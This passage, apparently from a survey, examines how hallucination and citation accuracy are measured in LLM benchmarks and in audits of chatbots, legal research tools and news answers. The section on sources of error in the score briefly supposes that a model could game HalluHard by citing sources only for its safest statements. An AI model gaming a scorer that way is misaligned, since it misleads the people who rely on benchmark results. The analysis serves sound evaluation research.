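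After each response, another LLM plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, even when the model can't search the web.

In law, research and medicine, the judge works through individual claims:

1. It extracts claims that come with a reference. Five claims from each response, chosen at random, go forward.
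2. It searches for evidence in up to five rounds and stops early if it has enough. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the cited work supports the claim. If it can't decide, another LLM with web search takes over.

A *reference failure* means the cited work doesn't exist or the citation misdescribes it. A *content failure* means the work doesn't support the claim. In this benchmark, a claim with either failure is a hallucination, even if the claim is true.

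In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a model generates the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real and correctly cited, but the benchmark's rules require answers that don't change over time. This is a content failure but not a reference failure, so a reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss it.

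For coding, the judge checks whether any part of the response installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or uses a function or option that doesn't exist. One such error fails the entire response.

### Reference failures and content failures

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues tested each model on 100 questions in law, research and medicine and on all 200 coding questions. The published results therefore cover 500 of the 950 questions. These are some of the hallucination rates:

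| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

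Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 on HalluHard, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, and Opus did slightly worse with it in coding. HalluHard's site lists both models with search at about 30%, although the average for GPT-5.2 is 38.2%. The average is awkward because it combines shares of claims in three areas with a share of whole responses in coding. Without coding, Opus's lead with search grows from 8 points to 15, because GPT-5.2 is well ahead in coding.

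Both models have had successors since these tests, so the rates are out of date as a description of the best systems. The two kinds of failure are of more lasting interest. On the research questions they were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other published rates:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
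| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Nearly every reference failure is also a content failure, since a work that doesn't exist can't support anything. The last column leaves these cases out and counts only claims that cite a real work correctly but say something the work doesn't support.

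Search halved this share for Opus but barely changed it for GPT-5.2, from 47% without search to 46% with it. Search did make far more of GPT-5.2's references correct. Among claims with a correct reference, the share without support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

The difference may come from the kind of source each model chose. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 may therefore have cited papers after seeing only an abstract or a search extract. If so, part of its content-failure rate is due to the search tool. Citing the original paper is also often the better choice for a researcher, but neither HalluHard nor ALCE's citation scoring accounts for the quality of a source.

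### Follow-up questions, reasoning and obscure facts

In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. The lower end of that range is too small to explain much of the rise. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer detail than opening questions, which would make them harder even for a model that had made no earlier mistakes. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, apparently because conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

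Reasoning before answering helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. GPT-5.2 also gave more sources to check when it reasoned, citing 920 different works at high effort compared with 647 with reasoning off. Its uneven results may be partly due to chance, because the more than 1,200 claims behind each rate come from only 100 conversations, and claims in the same conversation often share a source.

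A separate experiment with 350 short questions tested when models decline to answer. Some questions were about obscure but real things, such as an artwork in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Others asked in the same wording about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and answer wrongly about the obscure ones, probably because an obscure paper has left some trace in the training data, which makes a guess more likely, while an invented title has left none. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models guess when they have some chance of being right. A test using only invented items would therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

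### Agreement between the judge and people

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. Fan and colleagues used the labels to compare three automatic judges:

| Comparison | Same verdict on the reference | Same verdict on the content |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
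| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges were good at checking references and weaker on content. HalluHard's judge was the best on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model with search, but its lead was small. The judges' content percentages are consistent with 87, 84 and 81 matching verdicts out of 99 claims, and the students' 92.5% is consistent with 99 agreements out of 107, so the comparison seems to leave out the eight claims on which the students disagreed. If so, HalluHard's judge beat SAFE by six claims, and its 87.9% is further from human performance than it looks, because the test left out the most debatable claims.

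The judge's error rate of 12% makes the main results imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had content failures in 29.5% of its research claims. If every mistake by the judge were a false alarm, the true rate would be about 17%, and if every mistake were a missed failure, it would be about 42%. The true rate is probably between the two, and differences of a few points between models mean little. The drop from 83.9% without search is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

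### Sources of error in the score

HalluHard's score, like every score based on claims, depends on how the judge splits an answer into claims. The sentence about SimpleQA scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim. It would score 2 out of 3 if the judge separated its points about difficulty, range of topics and time-sensitive knowledge, because only the last is wrong.

The judge also extracts only claims with a reference. In the Everest example, it would skip the uncited claim about Hillary's bees. A model could exploit this by citing sources for its safest statements and leaving doubtful ones uncited, though the instruction to cite every factual claim discourages this.

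Fan and colleagues don't report recall, the part of F1@K that rewards an informative answer. They argue that taking five random claims from every response makes up for this. Sampling stops the longest answers from dominating a model's average, but a random sample has the same expected share of errors as the full answer, so a model that writes only a few safe claims still has an advantage. Of the three invented Everest answers, the short one would have a hallucination rate of 0% and the medium one an expected rate of 25%, even though the medium one contains three times as many supported claims.

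The judge can also make mistakes because it has access to only part of the evidence. SAFE reads only the extracts that a search engine returns, so it may reject a true claim if the support is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if an extract is vaguely worded. HalluHard's judge can open the full text, which matters most for technical papers, but it keeps only about 1,500 words. It can still miss a detail if the program that selects passages ranks the right one too low. It also couldn't open the links that Gemini's search tool returned, so Fan and colleagues left Gemini with search out of the results.

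HalluHard's most important limitation is that a true claim fails if its citation is wrong, as the claim about Hunt would, and a false claim passes if the cited source contains the same error. The benchmark therefore measures factuality only indirectly, through attribution. The two can differ widely when a model has no search tool, because it has to remember both a fact and a source for it. GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard without search, while GPT-5 models had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact. HalluHard's harder questions and its demand for citations must both account for some of that gap, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

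Fan and colleagues defend the requirement as a way to measure whether an answer is grounded in what the model learned. Nobody outside the company that trained a model can search its training data, so Fan and colleagues treat a correct citation as evidence that the model was drawing on that work. This inference is weak for models with search because, as Wallat and colleagues found, a model can write a sentence from memory and then attach a source that happens to fit. The requirement has a simpler justification for readers. A lawyer, for example, can't use a correct statement of the law if it cites a case that doesn't exist.

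### Citations in deep-research reports

Citations matter even more in the output of deep-research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) measures both *citation accuracy*, the percentage of citations that support their statements, and *effective citations*, the number that do. These resemble the precision and recall in F1@K, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations per report, far more than any other system in the comparison, but Perplexity Deep Research had clearly higher accuracy, so the order of these two systems depends on the measure. Researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026).

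*ReportBench* (2025) asks agents to write about subjects that published academic surveys already cover. It checks whether cited statements match their sources, and uses LLMs with web search to check whether uncited statements are true:

| Average per report | OpenAI Deep Research | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements | 88.2 | 96.2 |
| Share that match their source | 78.9% | 72.9% |
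| Uncited statements | 38.9 | 49.6 |
| Share that are true | 95.8% | 92.2% |

These averages imply that about 19 cited statements in an OpenAI report and 26 in a Gemini report didn't match their source. A reader who follows a citation in these reports will fail to find support about a quarter of the time. Only about 2 uncited statements in an OpenAI report and 4 in a Gemini report were false. This doesn't mean that citing sources makes an agent less accurate, because the two checks measure different things, and a cited statement can be true even if its source doesn't support it. Agents also probably leave out citations for common knowledge, which is easier to get right.

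*ReportBench* also compares each agent's references with those in the published survey. Gemini listed about 32 works per report and OpenAI about 10, but the survey cited only four or five works from either list. Each agent found 3% to 4% of the works the survey cited. Citation accuracy and HalluHard's score would not measure these omissions, because both are based only on the sources an agent chose.

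*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim from 0 to 2 for how well its cited source supports it, and calls the result factuality, although it measures attribution. The automatic scores differed from those of human experts by 0.29 on average. That figure comes from comparing averages for whole reports, so agreement on individual claims may be lower.

A better remedy for the confusion between truth and citation is to record two verdicts. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) do this. The grader first judges whether the original citation supports the claim, using only the cited source. It then judges whether the claim is true, using any evidence it has, and it may not use the extra evidence to rescue a bad citation. If the two Everest sources were web pages, and the grader also had reliable pages about Hillary and the mountain, the verdicts would probably be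 these:

| Claim | HalluHard | *CompareDR*: citation | *CompareDR*: fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first ascent was in 1953 | Passes | Supported | Supported |
| Everest is 8,840 m high | Passes | Supported | Contradicted |
| Hunt led the expedition | Hallucination | Insufficient material | Supported |
| Hillary kept bees | Not counted | Not cited | Supported |
| Hillary was Australian | Hallucination | Insufficient material | Contradicted |

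HalluHard gives the same verdict to the claims about Hunt and Hillary's nationality, although one needs a new citation and the other needs to be deleted. The paired verdicts distinguish the two claims and also reveal the wrong height. CompareDR labels a source "partial" if it supports only one part of a claim, and its instructions state that failing to obtain a source is not a contradiction. A PDF that won't open would therefore leave the citation unverified instead of counting against the claim.

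## Studies of AI products in use

Benchmarks usually test a language model under fixed conditions. Chatbots and AI search engines are products that combine a model with a search system, hidden instructions and an interface, and the company may change any of these without notice. Since 2023, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers have asked these products questions and checked the answers, mostly by hand. Each group defined errors in its own way.

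### Citations in search engines and medical answers

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was an early audit that looked only at attribution. It put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Trained annotators applied the "according to the source" test of Rashkin and colleagues to each sentence about the outside world, however obvious. They also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed before checking its citations.

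| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| **Average** | **51.5%** | **74.5%** | **4.50** |

On average, the cited pages fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat had the worst citations and the highest rating for usefulness, while Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest rating. The correlation between citation precision and rated usefulness was −0.96.

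Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. Bing Chat's sentences stayed closest to the wording of the cited pages, which makes citations accurate even when the copied text is irrelevant to the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from the averages of four search engines whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. It doesn't show that the more helpful-looking answers from any one engine have worse citations, but readers who hadn't checked the citations did give high ratings to an engine whose citations supported only one sentence in nine.

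These figures are now out of date, and NeevaAI closed the same year. But the annotators' labels are still in use as the Stanford-GenSearch data, on which Ding and colleagues compared eight scorers.

Wu and colleagues asked a similar question about medicine in a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper on a system called SourceCheckup. Unlike in the other studies, an LLM did most of the checking, and doctors assessed a sample of its verdicts. The paper covered seven models, 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement.

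Half of the responses were fully supported even though 30% of statements were unsupported, which suggests that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain responses. If they had been spread at random, only about 17% of responses with five statements would have been fully supported.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, cites SourceCheckup as evidence that a valid link doesn't guarantee a supported answer. The article separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. SourceCheckup deals with the first two. The third depends partly on the study's design, its date and the patients it covered, so a source can support a claim and still be a poor basis for a treatment decision.

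### Legal research tools

Lawyers need both a true statement of the law and an authority that supports it, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) combined two of the checks in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited an authority that did not support its claims. They counted a response as "incomplete" if it was a refusal, or if it was correct but had no citation for its main points. If each Everest claim were a whole answer, the false height would be a hallucination even though its source supports it. The claim about Hunt would also be a hallucination, because its cited source does not support it, and the claim about the bees would be incomplete because it has no citation.

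The study, which appeared in a journal in 2025, tested three products that search legal databases before answering. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters had said that its system avoided hallucinations. Magesh and his co-authors registered 202 questions in advance, so that they couldn't pick the ones that produced errors. There were 80 general research questions, 70 on points that vary by place or had changed over time, 30 on simple facts about cases, and 22 that contained a false premise. (HalluHard later reused questions from this study.)

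| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because most of its responses were incomplete. It searches a smaller library of articles by in-house lawyers, and when it gave a full answer with citations, the answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time. GPT-4, which answered without retrieving sources, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools.

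Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at its own usual rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained one. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two products' error rates.

Most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real documents. Westlaw reported that the US Supreme Court had found a broadcasting policy arbitrary, when the court had found the opposite. Lexis+ AI presented a ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Checking only that the cited case exists would catch neither error. The causes also differed between the products. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw, while faulty reasoning about the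 retrieved text contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, an error that a check of citations alone would miss. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that its database marks as bad law. If so, lawyers have no link to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

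A fourth person regraded 48 of the responses without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). This agreement is higher than in many of the studies of annotators, probably because the graders were legal experts working from detailed written rules.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have also filed documents citing cases that don't exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, a court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 over briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

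The entries show that these errors get past professionals who have a duty to check their work. But the count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many AI citations were correct. It also leaves out invented cases that a lawyer removed before filing and those that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. The count could rise eightfold without any change in the tools if, for example, four times as many lawyers used them and courts became twice as likely to catch an invented case.

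The count also covers only the kind of error that is easiest to prove. A judge can confirm in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief has reversed its meaning. The errors that Magesh and colleagues found most often are therefore likely to be rare in such a list, however common they are in practice.

### News answers

News poses a further problem because the facts keep changing. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest studies of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They reviewed about 3,000 answers and gave separate scores for accuracy, sourcing and other qualities, such as context and the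 separation of opinion from fact.

The results in the announcement by EBU (2025) were:

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems | 31% |
| Major accuracy problems | 20% |

Since 31% of the answers had a serious sourcing problem and 20% had a major inaccuracy, at least 11% had a sourcing problem but no major inaccuracy, which a single score would not have shown. The sourcing score is also broader than the attribution check, because an answer could fail on sourcing by giving no source or by making the source hard to find.

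Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of sourcing. If the four assistants gave about equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged around 35%, so the overall 45% isn't typical of the assistants. Including minor faults, 81% of answers had some problem, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

The BBC had published a similar study of its own in February 2025. The EBU and BBC warn against comparing its results directly with those from the 22 broadcasters. A fair comparison uses only the answers the BBC assessed in each round, and the share it judged to have significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Broadcasters have a stake in the findings because assistants reuse their journalism and may draw away their audience. Their criteria therefore deserve a close look, especially for sourcing, where a publisher may be stricter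 than a reader.

In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. They chose extracts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight chatbots to give each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search could trace every extract to its article. The chatbots were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages.

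This test measures whether a chatbot can find a source, not whether a cited source supports a claim. A chatbot could fail it and still summarise the news accurately. Few people paste in a paragraph to ask where it came from, so the 60% is better read as a measure of one weakness than as an error rate for news answers. The chatbots' lack of expressed doubt probably applies more widely, and it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

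Abstention also affects the results of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It asks chatbots about ten false claims in circulation, using some prompts designed to make them repeat the claim. NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of responses repeating a false claim rose less, from 26% to 35%.

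By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This test used new claims and 11 chatbots instead of 10, so the fall may not mean that the products improved. Seven months later, Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot's score therefore may not apply to other AI products, even those from the same company.

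### Outdated facts, missing caveats and changing answers

Most benchmarks ask each question once, and their makers prefer questions whose answers never change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has done nearly the reverse. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. Full Fact scores five qualities separately:

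- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is worded differently.
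- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

Of the three checks, only factuality has its own score. Attribution is scored partly under transparency, which also covers the quality of sources.

Full Fact calls the results mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Their weaknesses fell mainly into three groups.

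**Outdated facts.** Chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, a fault that other studies also found. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, German broadcaster DW's account of the EBU study, describes an answer that named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. An old article could still support that answer.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on a study of seven AI products in October 2026, just before the US midterms. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, did the research for a nonprofit and found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. More than half of the faulty answers were therefore unlikely to keep anyone from voting, but a plain error rate counts them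 the same as the more serious ones.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

**Missing caveats.** The four nations of the UK have different rules on many subjects, and several models gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK. For example, NHS prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but many adults in England pay. If a chatbot says "NHS prescriptions are free" and cites a Welsh government page, the source seems to support the claim, but the answer is wrong for many readers in England. Which?, a British consumer group, found similar errors in travel advice. Copilot wrongly told users that they are always entitled to a full refund if a flight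 is cancelled or delayed.

Methods that split an answer into claims may miss this kind of error because it is an omission. A checker could catch it only by considering whom the claim applies to, and the user may not have said where they live.

**Changing answers.** Full Fact also found a few clear cases of inconsistency, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 60 of 70 days, a test on one of those days has a one-in-seven chance of recording a wrong answer, and whatever the result, it cannot show that the answer varies. Asking the question every day reveals the variation but, like semantic entropy, misses an error that the chatbot repeats every time.

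In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, the charity Full Fact (2026) asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok neutral questions about suspicious claims just before publishing its own fact checks, then asked again afterwards. For example, three of the five models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all three corrected the error once the fact check was online. Other errors persisted, and some corrections introduced new mistakes. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

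In another case, a Gemini model rightly said that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. It linked to fake news articles as evidence.

### How far the results can be generalised

The Full Fact trial identified 39 major errors in five months, but the total number of answers is missing, so an error rate can't be calculated. The number of wrong answers is higher than 39, because one entry in the published list can cover up to four models. The 33 entries from before publication name about 60 wrong answers. The questions were also unusually hard, because each concerned a claim that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating, often an image or video without a reliable account online.

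Nearly every study has some selection of this kind. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult legal questions and say that their figures don't estimate how often lawyers' ordinary queries go wrong. They wanted to test the claim that search had solved the problem, and hard but realistic questions are enough for that. A company could make a better estimate from its users' real queries, but outsiders rarely have access to those.

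Small samples add uncertainty. With 202 questions, chance alone could move a hallucination rate of 17% by about 5 points in either direction. The Full Fact benchmark covers only 22 subjects, although five models answering 22 questions for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, which is plenty for measuring consistency. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, used ten topics chosen by one specialist and presents differences between topics only as a hypothesis.

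Products also change while people are studying them. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers from Lexis+ AI shifted during their tests, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The same question can also get a different answer a minute later, so nobody can repeat such a study exactly. Repeating the method on a fixed schedule, as the BBC and Full Fact have done, still shows whether results are changing. But testers have to send their questions to the company, and Full Fact also publishes its 22 questions and model answers so that others can check its work. A company could correct its chatbot's answers to those questions without making it more reliable on anything else.

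Companies dispute whether the tests reflect their products. In its earlier trial, Full Fact used the developer channels of OpenAI, Google and xAI instead of the public apps. OpenAI objected that this wasn't the usual ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

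The first objection is fair, since an app may search more widely or use a different model. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors. Fact checks of the claims were already online by then, so Gemini could have found the answers there. The retest doesn't show how the website would have answered on the first day.

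## Whether the benchmarks rank models alike

Someone comparing models on several of these benchmarks may find a different winner on each. Part of the disagreement is arithmetic, because tests that report a "hallucination rate", or something close to one, count different things and divide by different totals:

| Test | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries that its checker scores below 0.5 | Articles the model summarised |
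| AA-Omniscience | Wrong answers | Questions the model didn't answer correctly |
| HalluHard: law, medicine, research | Claims with a wrong or unsupportive citation | Cited claims in the sample, up to five per response |
| HalluHard: coding | Responses that use an invented package, function or option | All responses |
| RAGTruth | Responses with at least one unsupported passage | All responses |
| VeriScore | Unsupported claims | All checkable claims in an answer |

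(VeriScore itself reports the opposite figure, the share of claims that are supported.)

Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's new articles and 88% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. The first figure is a share of all its summaries, while the second is a share of only the questions it did not answer correctly. The two rates therefore don't show that the model is six times as reliable with a document as without one.

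The effect is easier to see with a single set of answers. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test, publishes how often each model was right and how often it declined. If every other reply counts as wrong, three models have these rates:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | o3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.4% | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| Declined | 1.4% | 1.9% | 67.6% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22% | 41% | 16% |
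| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 22% | 42% | 50% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 94% | 96% | 20% |

GPT-5 mini has the lowest rate of the three models on two of these measures and the highest on the third. Gemini 3 Pro's rate for the same answers is either 22% or 94%, depending on the measure.

Comparing ranks can show whether the same models do well on two tests, even if the scores are on different scales because one test counts summaries and the other counts claims. But a model's rank still depends on the scoring rule, as GPT-5 mini shows. Valjakka and colleagues add that scoring claims instead of whole answers doesn't determine whether a test measures if the claims are true or if a source supports them.

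### Fifteen models on four tests

Leaderboards are usually hard to compare because they test different models or different versions of the same one. The FACTS results from December 2025 avoid this problem because Cheng and colleagues gave all four of their tests to the same 15 models. Three of the tests cover grounding, closed-book recall and search, and the fourth has about 1,500 questions on images. A response to an image question passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the image, the answer key or common knowledge.

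These are the models' ranks, in order of their average score:

| Model | Grounding | Recall | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| o3 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
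| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 9 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| o4 mini | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 13 | 15 | 8 | 15 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* summarises how similar two such columns are. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the columns are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

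ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. o3 is 14th on grounding and 4th on recall, so its *d* is 10 and its *d*² is 100. Over all 15 models the squares add up to 402, and ρ = 1 − 2,412/3,360 = 0.28. The six pairs of tests give:

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Grounding and recall | 0.28 |
| Grounding and search | 0.04 |
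| Recall and search | 0.23 |
| Images and grounding | 0.54 |
| Images and recall | 0.54 |
| Images and search | −0.10 |

(The paper gives two search scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 74.5% and 69.8%. Using the lower one changes the correlations among the first three tests by less than 0.01.)

If two tests were unrelated, their scores across 15 models would still have a correlation further from zero than about 0.52 one time in twenty. None of the correlations between grounding, recall and search is close to that threshold. The image test's correlations with grounding and recall are both just past it, which is plausible because the image test requires a model to read a picture and to know about what it shows. But with six pairs to test, one or two narrow passes are weak evidence.

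The tests may still be related despite the low correlations. With only 15 models, an observed correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Models from one company also tend to resemble each other, so these 15 provide less information than 15 independent models would. Leaving out the three Gemini models changes which pair of tests seems to agree. The correlation between grounding and recall falls from 0.28 to −0.02, while the one between grounding and search rises from 0.04 to 0.42.

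o3 ranks fourth on both recall and search but fourteenth on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on grounding, ninth on recall and last on search. Chance in the choice of questions can't explain differences in rank this large, because the published margins of error are only about 2 or 3 points and the grounding scores range from 29.3% to 74.2%. It can explain small differences, such as those between second, third and fourth place on grounding, which are within a point of one another.

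Averaging the four tests hides these differences. o3 and Claude 4.5 Opus have similar overall scores (52.0 and 51.3), but o3 leads by 26.5 points on recall (57.1% to 30.6%) and Claude leads by 25.9 on grounding (62.1% to 36.2%). Claude is probably the better choice for summarizing contracts, and o3 for answering trivia without a search. The average is a better guide at the top of the ranking, where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are the only models in the first five on all three of grounding, recall and search.

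### Other studies and the question of a common factor

Earlier studies of long answers also found that rankings vary with the subject. *VERISCORE* (2024) tested 16 models in several domains. The rankings were quite different in some pairs of domains, such as biographies and explanations for a general reader, even though both required facts. *HALoGEN* (2025) covered nine domains, including writing code and supplying citations, and found that a model's hallucination rate in any one domain does not strongly predict its rate in the others.

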